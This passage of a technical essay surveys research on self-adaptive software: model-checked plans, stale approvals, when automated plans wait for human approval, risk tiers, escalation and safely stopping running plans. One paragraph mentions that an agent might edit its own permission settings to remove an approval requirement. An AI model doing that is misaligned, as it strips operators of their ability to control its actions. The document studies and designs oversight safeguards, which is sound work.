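Suppose the shop's plan for moving a database copy has three steps, each modeled as succeeding with probability 0.98. The whole plan then succeeds with probability 0.98³, or about 0.94, and meets a requirement of at least 0.92. But if each step really succeeds with probability 0.97, the plan succeeds with probability of about 0.91 and should have failed the check, which passed it because the model was wrong, even though the calculation was correct. Real plans have branches and retries, so they soon have too many states to work through by hand.

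Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, built such checks into the loop. Before deployment, their method, ENTRUST, uses the model checker UPPAAL to prove properties of the managing system, for example that it can't get stuck, that it finishes every analysis it starts, and that it eventually carries out every plan it makes. Each proof typically took several minutes. While the system runs, another model checker, PRISM, checks the managed system using a model that the monitor updates with new measurements.

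The main example is a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. For every ten metres it travels, it should take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements, and its sensors should use no more than 120 joules. The managing system can switch sensors on or off and choose among 21 speeds, which gives 147 configurations with at least one sensor on.

In one scenario, sensor 3 slows from four measurements a second to one. PRISM evaluates all 147 configurations. The analysis discards those that break a requirement and picks the best of the rest using a formula that weighs energy against speed. The vehicle switches sensor 1 on and sensor 3 off, keeps sensor 2 running, and travels at 3.2 metres a second. It covers ten metres in about 3.1 seconds, and in that time the two sensors take roughly 28 measurements, enough to leave 20 accurate ones. With its old configuration, the vehicle would have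 collected only 13. PRISM computes averages here, so some stretches of ten metres may still yield fewer than 20.

PRISM took less than 10 milliseconds per configuration and less than 1.5 seconds in total. The time grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Calinescu and colleagues consider their implementation suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. PRISM also has a faster simulation mode, but its results are only approximate.

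If the managing system finds no suitable configuration within two seconds, the vehicle stops. Calinescu and colleagues used UPPAAL to prove before deployment that the managing system always selects this fallback in time. They also applied ENTRUST to a currency trading system, where the fallback is to skip the order so that the system never trades on wrong or outdated figures. Checking its 64 configurations took up to about two seconds, which is also the time limit, so a slightly larger system might skip many orders because the checks would not finish in time.

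ENTRUST also produces an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets its requirements. Engineers write most of the argument before deployment and leave gaps for whatever depends on conditions at run time. After each reconfiguration, the managing system fills those gaps with PRISM's new results and stores that version, so auditors can later look up why the system had a certain configuration at a given time. Where a person supervises the system, Calinescu and colleagues expect operators to use the assurance case to endorse major reconfiguration plans before they take effect.

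This gives the operator better grounds for a decision than a bare request for approval. The experiments tested whether ENTRUST made correct decisions and valid arguments, how fast it was and whether it suited different kinds of system, but not whether an operator can judge a plan from such a document. In the main example, an operator couldn't endorse anything, because an underwater vehicle cannot stay in contact during its mission.

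ENTRUST also does not check whether the requirements themselves are correct. If the shop's owner mistypes her target, it will produce a well-supported argument for a plan that meets the wrong target, such as removing her servers.

ENTRUST chooses from configurations that its designers can enumerate. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) uses PRISM to check plans written by a language model. In the paper's main test, an agent must visit three goals on a grid in the right order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.7 and slips to the left or right with probability 0.15 each. The agent must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8 and avoid the obstacle on each leg with probability at least 0.7.

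The language model writes general rules rather than a route. For instance, one rule allows any move that brings the agent closer to the next goal, as long as the move can't slip into the obstacle's path. The same rules can therefore work on many maps, but only PRISM can establish whether they meet the requirements on a particular map.

When a new map arrives, the managing system first checks its current list of rules. If that list fails, it checks the others in its library, and if none passes, it has the language model write a new one. PRISM reports where and why each draft falls short, and the language model revises it. In one example, the current list reaches the second goal before the third with probability 0.793, just under the required 0.8, so the system rejects it and obtains a new list that achieves 0.822. If no draft passes, the system postpones the run by default.

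Lists by Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent language model, passed on 91 percent of new random maps and 89 percent of new maps that shared a layout pattern. The best controllers that learned from examples or by trial and error passed on 77 and 60 percent, respectively. The model's first drafts, before any feedback or repair, passed on 76 and 43 percent. On average, they passed on no more than half of the maps they were written for. A first draft can look sensible, so a system that ran it unchecked would often break the requirements without anyone knowing.

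Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while writing a new one took 808, so reusing a stored list saves time when it is good enough. Stored lists were good enough for 30 or 31 of the 36 maps across three sequences.

The results were worse on the video game Pac-Man, where the chance of being caught had to stay at or below 0.56. No list passed on games longer than 20 steps, although at 50 steps the best possible strategy would have met the requirement with 0.009 to spare. In its trial runs, the managing system correctly postponed the longer games. But a shop can't postpone Friday evening, so it would need a fallback for plans that fail the check.

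The guarantees assume exact models, as Arya and colleagues acknowledge. On the grid, the probability of a slip is exactly 0.15 on each side because the researchers set it. The shop's engineers would have to estimate the probability that a database copy fails, perhaps from a few dozen past moves, and PRISM's answer would be no more accurate than that estimate.

### A verified fallback

Each of these checks can pass a bad plan if the check's model is wrong. Simplex, an architecture from control engineering, limits the consequences. An advanced controller that nobody has fully verified runs the system while conditions are safe, and a switch hands control to a simpler, verified controller before the system reaches a state it can't recover from. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) groups Simplex with methods that switch to a backup or filter actions based on current or predicted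 safety.

Diemert and Weber's heater can have an independent safety monitor, which is similar to the backup controller in Simplex. If the outflow exceeds 90 °C, the monitor closes a valve and cuts the power within two seconds. With this monitor in place, the managing system may try any controller setting, provided the engineers can show that the monitor is reliable and that no setting interferes with it. The monitor shuts the heater down, while the Simplex backup controller keeps the system running, usually with lower performance.

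The switch still needs a model, although a simpler one than a model of everything the plan might do. Suppose the water must never exceed 90 °C. If it can warm by at most one degree a second and the valve takes two seconds to close, the switch has to act at 88 °C. If the heating element is stronger than the engineers assumed, the water can pass 90 °C before the valve closes.

A fallback also has to be safe in the situation where it is used. The underwater vehicle can stop, and the trading system can skip a trade. The shop has no obvious safe state, because keeping the current number of servers is fine on a quiet night but may bring the site down during a sale. Its engineers may need several fallbacks and a rule for choosing between them, which they would also have to verify.

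### When an approval goes stale

Suppose that at 14:00, when traffic is light, the shop's check permits the removal of two servers. The executor removes them at 14:02, just after a newsletter has brought in thousands of customers. The removal is a mistake because the approval is stale, meaning that it was correct when given but no longer holds when the action is carried out.

Security engineers call the general problem "time of check to time of use". For example, a program checks that it has permission to open a file, but an attacker replaces the file before the program opens it. Shraga and colleagues point out that self-adaptive software can have this problem without an attacker, because the system keeps changing by itself. Amazon Web Services' outage in October 2025 involved a stale check of this kind.

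More thorough checks tend to be more out of date by the time the plan runs, because they take longer. GuardedAct's simulation takes about eight seconds, and the real services keep changing during that time.

To measure how often approvals become outdated, Shraga and colleagues recorded runs of five simulated self-adaptive systems. At each step, a fixed program, the reference checker, determined whether the action proposed by the managing system was acceptable. They then used the program to recheck the same action against the system's state several steps later. After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3 percent of cases in a system that distributes computing jobs and in 48.4 percent in a wireless sensor network.

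These figures include changes in both directions, so some of the changes are refusals that would have become approvals. The figures also can't be converted to a common number of seconds, because a step lasts longer in some systems than in others.

A faster check doesn't always help. It helped considerably in a simulated online marketplace, where 16.5 percent of verdicts changed after one step and 32.7 percent after eight, but in the sensor network nearly half had changed after a single step. One possible reason is that the measured value kept crossing the limit, although Shraga and colleagues caution that the cause can't be determined from the curves.

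They propose giving each approval an expiry time that depends on the state of the system. An approval should last longer when the measured value is far from its limit, and less long when that value has been changing quickly. The number of steps for which it remains valid, its validity horizon, is

horizon = safety margin ÷ recent volatility

The safety margin is the distance between the latest reading and the limit. The volatility is a running average of how much the reading has changed per step. At each step, the new average is 0.1 times the latest change plus 0.9 times the old average. The volatility can't go below a small floor, because otherwise a reading that happens not to move would make an approval valid forever. The horizon also can't exceed a fixed cap.

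The sensor network may lose at most 10 percent of its data packets, so the limit is 0.10. Suppose the latest reading is 0.06 and the volatility is 0.01 per step. The margin is 0.04, so the approval is valid for 0.04 ÷ 0.01 = 4 steps. If the check takes two seconds and each step lasts 0.25 seconds, the approval is eight steps old when it arrives, so the system discards it and runs the fallback. The approval would have been in time if the check had taken one second or less, or if the reading had been 0.02.

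The horizon over which a check holds starts when the sensor takes the reading, not when the approval arrives, so any delay in collecting and transmitting the data also uses up part of it.

Shraga and colleagues then measured how many approvals had expired after eight steps, meaning that the checker had approved the action at first but would have refused it by the time of use:

| Simulated system | Expired approvals without the rule | With the rule |
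|---|---|---|
| Wireless sensor network | 24.0% | 0% |
| Edge and cloud computing | 24.7% | 0% |
| Online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Object detection | 6.8% | 0% |
| Job distribution | 3.4% | 0.6% |

A rule could achieve such results by rejecting almost everything, so the effect of its refusals on performance matters too. Shraga and colleagues measured overall performance only in the sensor network. The score was −960 both with their expiry rule and with no expiry rule. It fell to −1,050 with a version that considered only the margin, and to −1,200 with a fixed deadline for every approval. This suggests that giving every approval the same lifetime, probably the first idea most engineers would have, can reduce performance needlessly, though it is only one result from one simulator.

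The rule is a heuristic and guarantees nothing. Dividing the margin by the largest possible change in the reading per step would give a safe horizon, but that maximum is usually unknown, so Shraga and colleagues use the recent average change instead. In the example, a sudden jump of 0.05 would break the limit within one step, although the rule allowed four. The rule also follows only one measured quantity, so it can miss the sensors' batteries running out while packet loss looks steady.

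The main test also used approvals from the reference checker, not from a language model. In a separate test, four language models, all small or fairly old, approved actions in the sensor network. Between 11.5 and 36.8 percent of the actions they approved were unacceptable eight steps later. Those figures include both approvals that were wrong from the start and approvals that became wrong later. Nobody has tested the expiry rule on a language model's approvals.

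According to Shraga and colleagues, the hazard applies to any delayed approver whose verdict depends on a changing system. That includes people, who usually take longer than programs. Suppose the shop's managing system measures every 15 seconds, and pages load in 0.3 seconds with a limit of 0.5. If the volatility is 0.02 seconds per step, an approval to remove a server is valid for ten steps, or two and a half minutes. An engineer who takes five minutes to respond will approve the removal after that period has ended.

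One remedy is to repeat the check immediately before the action, which shortens the gap but doesn't close it. Shraga and colleagues also suggest that each approval should record what the approver checked and when, how long the approval lasts or when to repeat the check, and which fallback applies afterwards. The engineer, for example, could approve the removal of two servers within the next ten minutes, provided that pages still load in under 0.3 seconds when the executor starts, and specify that the servers otherwise stay in place. A program can check these conditions in milliseconds just before the removal.

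Plans with several steps need this even more. The shop's Friday plan includes a wait, so an approval for the whole plan is at least five minutes old when the database move begins. It is older still when the executor reaches the last action, deleting the old copy. Nobody can undo that deletion, so it should have its own fresh check.

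## When should a plan wait for a person?

A program can recheck the number of database copies just before the shop's plan deletes the old one. The owners may also want an engineer to approve the deletion, because nobody can undo it. If she is asleep, the shop spends a few dollars keeping an unneeded copy until morning. Waiting for her is worse when the plan is to add servers at the start of a sale, because customers leave while the request sits unread on her phone.

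A rough calculation shows when waiting pays off. Let q be the probability that a plan is wrong, c the probability that the engineer notices, H the harm a wrong plan does and D the cost of the delay. The plan should wait if

q × c × H > D

If one deletion in 50 is wrong, each wrong deletion costs the shop $100,000, and the engineer catches eight mistakes in ten, her review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $100,000 = $1,600 per deletion, far more than the delay costs. If one in 20 decisions to add servers is wrong and each mistake costs $10, her review saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $10 = $0.40 per decision, while a ten-minute delay during a sale could lose the shop hundreds of dollars in orders.

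The formula leaves out the good plans she might wrongly refuse. The value of c is the least certain part, and it falls towards zero if she approves requests without really reviewing them. The off-switch game, a formal model of a machine that can let a person switch it off, involves a similar comparison between the machine's judgement and the person's.

### What happens if nobody answers

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, distinguish approval before execution, review afterwards, and escalation when there are signs of risk. With the veto window, a fixed time in which a person can refuse a plan, that makes four arrangements. They differ most when the person is away:

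| Arrangement | What the person does | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every plan | Agrees to each plan before it starts | No plan runs, not even an urgent or harmless one |
| Approval by risk class | Agrees only to plans in the higher classes | Low-risk plans run, and the others wait or lapse |
| Veto window | May refuse the plan within a fixed time | The plan runs when the time is up |
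| Review afterwards | Reads the record of what the system did | The plan has already run, and any mistake remains |

Approving every plan soon becomes impractical. Kubernetes' autoscaler recalculates every 15 seconds, or 5,760 times a day. If only one calculation in 50 led to a plan, an engineer would receive about 115 approval requests a day, one every 12.5 minutes, including at night.

Most published systems that use language models for IT operations leave every change to a person. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, audited 22 of them, judging each by what its evaluation tested, not what its designers intended. Fourteen only give advice, which a person judges and carries out. Six can also gather evidence by themselves but can't change anything. The other two can make changes within narrow limits, but neither has evidence from a controlled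 comparison in production. Companies may run more autonomous systems that they haven't written about publicly.

If nobody answers a request, the system can drop the action or hold it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling business agents, leaves that choice to each organisation. Dropping the action is safe only if the shop can tolerate its current condition, which on Friday evening means slow pages until someone wakes up. Holding it risks a stale approval, because the engineer may approve Friday's plan on Saturday morning, when the traffic has gone.

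*Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents execute, guards against this by re-evaluating the action after each approval. This would stop Friday's plan on Saturday, but only if one of the rules refers to traffic.

If the operator doesn't act in time, the system can also fall back on an automatic method. One strategy that Cámara and colleagues wrote for their sensor network notifies an operator to add a machine by hand, then waits 50 seconds. If some devices are still unattached, it adds a machine automatically. This works because the automatic method is safe, though less effective. But the strategy has no step for an operator who is halfway through the job when the 50 seconds end, so she and the software could work on the same devices. Deleting a database copy has no safe automatic substitute, so if nobody answers, the old copy should stay.

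With a veto window, silence counts as permission, so the length of the window matters a lot. Suppose the engineer reads 60 percent of alerts within five minutes. A five-minute window leaves a 40 percent chance that the plan runs before she sees it. Alerting a second engineer with the same habits would cut this to 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4) if the two acted independently. They probably don't, because they sleep at the same hours and each may assume the other is dealing with it.

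A longer veto window gives people more time to catch mistakes, but it delays every good plan. The plan's approval can also expire before the window ends. In the earlier example, an approval to remove a server was valid for two and a half minutes, so after a ten-minute window the managing system would have to repeat the check. A veto window suits actions that can wait a little and be reversed, such as removing a server on a quiet afternoon. It protects poorly against deletions, because one missed alert is enough to lose the data.

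Reviewing a system's actions afterwards does not delay them. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026), on operating cloud networks, describes a stage at which agents resolve certain kinds of incident without approval, while people audit the results and set policy. Limits on the agents' authority and on how much of the network they can affect, together with automatic rollback, are supposed to keep mistakes small. But if nobody reads the records, the system can keep repeating the same mistake.

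### Do people become a bottleneck?

Most self-adaptive software in industry involves people somewhere. For *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022), Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues surveyed 184 practitioners, 100 of whom had worked with such systems. Of those 100, 19 worked mainly with fully automated systems, 31 with partly automated ones and 47 with both, while one of the remaining three wrote "fully-automated till first incident".

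When the researchers asked practitioners which problems they would like help with, one answered that the volume of data was getting too large for people to process: "People get to be the bottleneck for throughput." Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation*, later advised researchers to design their test systems for a human on the loop. They say that practitioners prefer to supervise, and that people who take part in every adaptation become a bottleneck.

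The evidence for this is weaker than the guideline suggests. Twenty participants at a research conference drafted the guidelines from the answers of 113 practitioners, and neither publication reports how many of those practitioners complained of a bottleneck. In the larger survey, the remark is one of nine entries in a category of requests for help with automation.

Ninety-one practitioners explained how they make sure they can trust their systems. They mentioned human supervision 22 times, less often than extensive testing (58) or monitoring at run time (27) but more often than verification (3). Some regard supervision as temporary. One wrote "Human supervision until confident", and another described relaxing it gradually once a system has gone live. For one mining company, by contrast, an engineer has to approve the software's results before the teams at the mine act on them.

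*To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed what 860 Microsoft developers wrote in July 2025 about where they did and did not want AI. The 283 who answered about infrastructure and operations wanted AI to have write access to production systems only with human approval. Across all kinds of work, developers set such limits even on tasks they thought AI could handle, so Choudhuri and colleagues doubt that better models alone will shift these limits. These are stated preferences from one company, and developers may accept in practice what they reject in a survey.

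Sorting plans by risk can avoid bottlenecks by reducing the number of decisions people must make, while still requiring their approval for plans with serious consequences. This works only if few plans end up in the higher risk classes, which can be hard to achieve. GuardedAct, which simulates repairs before running them, still sent 35 percent of its actions to a person.

### Sorting plans by risk

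One practitioner told Weyns and colleagues that they knew of no framework defining what a self-adaptive system can safely execute automatically. Designers have since proposed several, mostly for agents built on language models.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a deployed platform for scientific computing whose agents have three settings. In "assist", the agent only proposes changes, and the user makes them. In "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. In "approve", the default, it can freely edit files in the user's project folders but needs confirmation to write anywhere else. It also needs confirmation each time it submits a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The developers restricted writes outside the project folders because the agent might otherwise edit its own permission settings and remove the approval requirement.

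Risk also depends on where an action takes place. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) proposes four tiers for agents that manage Kubernetes: an action may run automatically, run with a notification, need approval, or be off limits. The tier depends on both the type of action and the environment, so restarting a program could be automatic on a test system and need approval in production. Each approval covers a single call and expires. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the design works.

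A compact rule appears in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The agent hands a decision to a person if

p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or its cost > B

where p is the estimated chance of success, τ is the lowest acceptable chance and B is the amount the agent may spend by itself. Say the shop sets τ at 0.9 and B at $300. A plan to add two servers for $40, with an estimated chance of success of 0.95, runs at once. A plan that costs $400 goes to the engineer, as does any deletion, however confident the planner is.

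The weak part of this rule is p, because a planner that misjudges the situation is likely to misjudge its own chances too, so a confident mistake passes the first test. The second test is more reliable, since designers can list the irreversible actions beforehand. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating business agents, similarly requires an agent to classify the action and assess the extent of its possible impact before restarting a production component. If the impact is uncertain, the agent must hold the action or escalate.

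Some coding agents use a boundary instead of a list. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), OpenAI's Codex runs commands automatically inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't spread, and requests approval only when a command would reach outside the sandbox. This greatly reduces requests, but it helps the shop's managing system little because that system's whole job is to change the live shop.

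Classes also usually apply to single actions, but a series of actions can cause damage too. Practitioners told Weyns and colleagues that a sequence of acceptable automatic actions could cause an outage worse than the original problem. An engineer would be more likely to spot this risk if she saw the whole plan. Some agents already bundle related actions into one request, mainly to interrupt people less often. But an engineer who objects to one step may then have to refuse them all. The shop could let her approve the Friday plan as a whole and ask her again before the deletion, which needs a fresh check anyway.

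### How likely is the operator to succeed?

A request that deserves a person's attention may still reach the wrong person, or the right one at a bad moment. Cámara and colleagues built a model of this for operators who carry out a change themselves. It has three factors:

- Opportunity is whether the operator can do the task at all. She has to be on site and not busy with something else.
- Willingness covers passing conditions that affect her readiness to do it, such as stress.
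- Capability covers lasting attributes, such as training.

Without the opportunity, the managing system doesn't consider the operator. With it, her chance of success is willingness × capability. For stress s on a scale from 0 to 10, willingness is (10 − s) ÷ 10. For training t on a scale from 0 to 1, capability is 1 if t is above 0.8, t ÷ 3 if t is below 0.4, and t itself in between. Three operators who are on site and free might compare like this:

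| Training | Stress | Willingness | Capability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The third operator is perfectly calm and would still fail nine times in ten. These functions are crude, because they make capability jump from 0.13 to 0.40 when training rises from 0.39 to 0.40. A real operator's capability would not jump like that. Cámara and colleagues present no measurements to support the functions.

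The model then compares two ways of adding a machine to the sensor network. The automatic way raises capacity by 80 requests a second and always succeeds. The operator's way raises it by 150 for the same running cost but takes longer and may fail, in which case the automatic way follows. At each moment the system earns a utility, calculated with the same weights as the shop's: 0.8 for performance and 0.2 for cost. A model checker computes the highest total that the system can guarantee over 200 time steps. Cámara and colleagues repeated the calculation for a whole grid of training and stress levels and averaged the results:

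| Strategy | Average total utility |
|---|---|
| Always automatic | 112.75 |
| Always the operator first | 114.66 |
| Whichever is better in each case | 118.17 |

The operator was the better choice in about 45 percent of the states, but never when her training was below 0.4 or her stress was above 8.

Choosing case by case therefore beats full automation by 5.42 points, or 4.8 percent. The paper reports a larger improvement, 8.93 points or nearly 8 percent, but it compares the better strategy in each state with the worse one, and no existing system would use the worse one in every state. The averages also give equal weight to every combination of training and stress, including untrained operators in a panic, so a company with well-trained staff would probably gain more by involving them.

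On an evenly spaced grid, the 45 percent corresponds to choosing the operator whenever her chance of success is above roughly one in six. By that standard, the system would call on the first two operators in the table but not the third. The threshold is presumably so low because a failed attempt only delays the switch to the automatic method. An engineer who approves a deletion has no such backup, so a one-in-six chance of judging it correctly would be far too low.

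Cámara and colleagues planned experiments with live operators but did not run them. Their model covers people who carry out changes, not people who approve them, but the idea should still partly apply to approval. If the shop's on-call engineer is on a plane, she has no opportunity to respond, and the request should go straight to someone else.

A later chapter, *Evaluating Trade-offs of Human Involvement in Self-adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Garlan and colleagues, 2016), argues that the decision to involve operators should itself be adaptive, because training, attention and ability differ between people and change in the same person. These are hard to measure in practice. A duty roster shows who is on call, and a personnel file may show what training they have had, but few engineers would want their employer's software to monitor their stress.

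### A limit on harmful repairs

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses records of past incidents to learn when a repair is safe enough to run automatically. For each incident, the system can run one of the available repairs, escalate to a person, wait for more evidence, or deliberately do nothing.

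In training, the system earns 1 point for resolving an incident and nothing for a partial repair or an escalation, and it loses points for a repair that fails or makes things worse. With these points as the reward, the task is to

maximise the expected reward, subject to: rate of harmful repairs ≤ ε

where the operators of the service choose ε. Dai and colleagues set it at 0.10. Their definition of a harmful repair includes one that simply doesn't work.

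The system also scores each repair's risk, because the chance of success alone says too little. Two repairs in the paper show why:

| Repair | Chance of success | Blast radius | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a database | 70% | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Clear a cache (a store of temporary copies) | 70% | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and reversibility is the estimated chance of undoing the repair in time. A system that ranked repairs only by their chance of success would treat clearing the cache and restarting the database as equal, although a failed clearing is a nuisance and a failed restart may take down much of the application.

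A third score measures uncertainty. Five models, each trained on a different sample of the records, predict the outcome, and the score rises as their predictions diverge. This is better than relying on a planner's own confidence, because the predictions tend to diverge in situations unlike any in the records. But the score can't reveal an error that all five models have learned from the records.

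Each score has its own threshold, and the system rejects a repair that fails any one of them. In one test incident, a network fault cut off the payment service. The repair with the best record for such faults was a restart, but it might have corrupted payments in progress and affected six other services. Its irreversibility (1 minus reversibility) was 0.59, above the threshold of 0.55, so the system rejected it. Draining connections from the service passed all three thresholds, and the system did it without involving anyone. The incident was over in 52 seconds. Averaging the restart's three scores (0.52, 0.59 and 0.38) would have given about 0.50, which might have hidden its poor reversibility.

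For the main test, Dai and colleagues injected faults into a demonstration railway booking application with 41 services. They compared their system with a runbook, a list of the standard repair for each type of fault:

| | Runbook | Risk-constrained system |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents resolved | 76.1% | 78.6% |
| Harmful repairs | 18.3% | 11.2% |
| Decisions escalated to a person | 0% | 36.5% |

Harmful repairs fell by 39 percent, but the system also passed more than a third of its decisions to people. The incidents counted as resolved include those a person resolved after an escalation, so the 78.6 percent is a joint result of software and people.

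The 11.2 percent may also understate how often the system's own repairs did harm. The limit in training applies to all decisions, including escalations. If the reported rate does too, then of every 100 decisions, at most 63.5 were repairs that the system carried out, and 11.2 of those did harm, which is at least 17.6 percent. A repair that the system ran by itself would then have been almost as likely to do harm as one from the runbook, and most of the improvement would have come from running fewer repairs.

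Dai and colleagues' method looks better in a comparison where they adjusted several systems until each escalated about 34 percent of its decisions. It had 11.4 percent harmful repairs, against 13.8 to 14.8 percent for the alternatives, so it seems to choose better which decisions to escalate. It is less clear whether this is because it keeps the risk scores separate. A version with a single combined score had 15.2 percent harmful repairs, but it also escalated only 15.2 percent of its decisions.

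The 11.2 percent rate is above the 10 percent limit used in training. With a limit of 5 percent, the rate was 7.8 percent, also too high, and with a limit of 20 percent, it was 16.2 percent. The limit restricts only an average over the training records, so it is not a hard constraint, although the paper calls it a hard operational requirement. Dai and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee, because the limit carries over to new incidents only if the records cover whatever the system will meet, which nobody can verify. Judging by the three results, owners who wanted a rate of at most 10 percent would have had to set the limit at about 8 percent and accept more escalations.

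The operators in those records were also simulated. A program chose the repairs, a quarter of the time at random. The application's responses were real, because Dai and colleagues ran every repair on an isolated copy and observed what happened. But the part of the system that decides when to escalate learned from the program's mistakes, and real engineers may make mistakes in other situations.

That part also takes the engineers' workload into account. With the on-call staff at half load, the system escalates 27.8 percent of its decisions, compared with 37.1 percent for a version with a fixed threshold. At 80 percent load, the figures are 2.8 and 7.2 percent. This directly addresses the complaint about bottlenecks, and it makes some sense, because a request doesn't protect anyone if nobody has time to read it. But engineers are busiest during large outages, when a wrong repair can do the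 most damage and the system has the least experience to go by. The shop would be safer if workload affected only the escalation of repairs that someone can reverse, and deletions always waited for the engineer, however busy she is.

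## How can a running plan be stopped, overridden or undone?

An engineer may approve the shop's database move and want to halt it minutes later, perhaps because the new machine has begun to report disk errors. What she can still achieve depends on how far the plan has got. Suppose it moves the copy that records new orders. Redirecting the traffic then takes two actions, so the whole move has four steps:

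1. Create a new copy on an idle machine and fill it with the data.
2. Block new orders on the old copy, so that the new one can catch up on the last few changes.
3. Redirect the traffic to the new copy and accept orders there.
4. Delete the old copy.

The executor blocks orders and then redirects the traffic, normally ten seconds later. In between, customers can look at products but can't buy anything. The engineer's command arrives during this interval.

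### Five powers behind one button

A button labeled "stop" could give her any of five powers, and they leave the shop in different states:

| Power | What it does | State of the shop afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the plan where it is | Nobody can buy anything until she resumes the plan |
| Stop | Cancels the remaining steps | Nobody can buy anything until someone lifts the block, and an unused copy occupies a machine |
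| Override one action | Forbids the deletion, for example, while the plan continues | Orders resume on the new copy within seconds, and the old copy stays |
| Roll back | Returns the shop to its state before the plan | Orders resume on the old copy, and the new one is gone |
| Take over | Bars the managing system from the database so that she can work by hand | Nobody can buy anything until she finishes the move or lifts the block herself |

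Pausing the plan here keeps the shop closed while the engineer decides what to do. The plan's checks also go out of date during the pause, so the managing system should repeat them before it resumes.

An override can do damage if it cancels too few steps. If an operator forbids redirecting traffic to a new copy and the executor moves on, the next step deletes the old copy while all the traffic still goes there. Forbidding an action therefore has to cancel the steps that rely on it. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for autonomous agents, keeps a graph of which steps depend on which. When a step fails, the system notifies the dependent ones and rolls back or replans only that part of the task. An executor could treat an override the same way.

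Anyone who takes over needs to know which steps have already happened. SAFEFLOW helps by logging every action as either incomplete or complete, but an action logged as incomplete may already have taken effect. The executor may have sent the command to block orders and crashed before it recorded the result. The engineer still has to check the database itself, using tools that don't go through the managing system. For this reason, Yang and colleagues want the ordinary web consoles and command lines to remain available alongside AI agents.

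### Why halting at once can do more harm than finishing

Suppose customers place 30 orders a minute. If the executor finishes the redirection, the ten-second interruption affects about five orders. If it halts immediately and the engineer needs ten minutes to work out what has happened, the interruption affects about 300.

In *A model for change management*, Kramer and Magee (1988) wanted changes to leave a running system consistent and to disturb it as little as possible. Halting the plan after the block achieves only the first aim, because it leaves no order half written but keeps the shop closed.

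Their later paper, *The evolving philosophers problem* (1990), takes its name from a puzzle in which philosophers around a table share forks and each needs two to eat. Replacing a philosopher at the wrong moment can leave all of them waiting forever for a neighbor's fork. The paper's solution is to change a component only while it is quiescent, meaning that it is idle and no transaction under way or about to begin needs it.

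To make a component quiescent, the managing system has to halt every other component that might start a transaction involving it. This can be disruptive. In the emergency-response software that Sadeghi, Esfahani and Malek (2017) describe in *Ensuring the Consistency of Adaptation through Inter- and Intra-Component Dependency Analysis*, replacing the map component means halting five others, including the user interface at headquarters. Sadeghi and colleagues call the method pessimistic because it counts every possible dependency, although only some are active at any time.

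In the shop, the old copy of the database becomes quiescent once the block is in place and the database has written the last order. That is the safest time to replace it, but the shop can't sell anything then. Stopping the plan at that point protects the data, but the owners lose money every second until sales resume.

Sadeghi and colleagues compare less disruptive ways to replace a component. Under version consistency, either the old or the new version of a component handles an entire transaction, so a checkout that began on the old version finishes on it. Under tranquility, the managing system may replace a component unless it has already taken part in an active transaction that may need it again. Their own method, Savasana, analyses the program's code to find further safe moments. An executor could use similar rules to decide when a stop may take effect. But in a busy shop a safe moment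 may take a while to come, and an engineer who has pressed the button would want to know how long the wait will be.

Another approach is to design the plan so that most of its intermediate states are safe. In *Adding Safeness to Dynamic Adaptation Techniques*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues require that a change not interrupt an atomic communication, an exchange that could cause errors if it broke off halfway. The change must also preserve the dependency invariants, the relationships between components that have to hold throughout. Their software draws a graph in which the points are configurations that satisfy the invariants and the arrows are actions that lead from one to another. Each arrow has a weight that reflects drawbacks such as delay, and the software picks the route with the lowest total weight.

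Their example is a video server that sends an encrypted stream to a laptop and a handheld computer, and that has to change from 64-bit to 128-bit encryption. Installing the new encoder first would produce video that neither client could decode. Removing the old encoder and decoders first would leave the video unencrypted. The handheld also has no room for two decoders at once. The safe route has five actions:

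- replace the handheld's decoder with one that handles both kinds of encryption
- add a 128-bit decoder to the laptop
- switch the server to the 128-bit encoder
- remove the laptop's old decoder
- give the handheld its final 128-bit decoder

The route takes five actions, each with a cost of 10, for a total of 50. Actions that replace several components at once have a cost of between 50 and 150 each. The longer route is also easier to interrupt, because the video still works and stays encrypted after every action.

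For the shop, the invariants could be that at least two complete copies exist and that exactly one accepts orders. The block breaks the second invariant until the redirection restores it. A stop that arrives between the two steps should therefore take effect at the nearest safe configuration, which the executor can reach by redirecting the traffic or lifting the block. If, for example, the engineer intervened because of disk errors on the new machine, the executor should lift the block and keep using the old copy.

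In *Correct Execution of Reconfiguration for Stateful Components*, Hammer and Knapp proved that a plan they execute in small, local steps is indistinguishable from a change made all at once. A person who halts the plan halfway loses that guarantee, which is a good reason to write down safe stopping points before the plan starts.

### Compensating for completed steps

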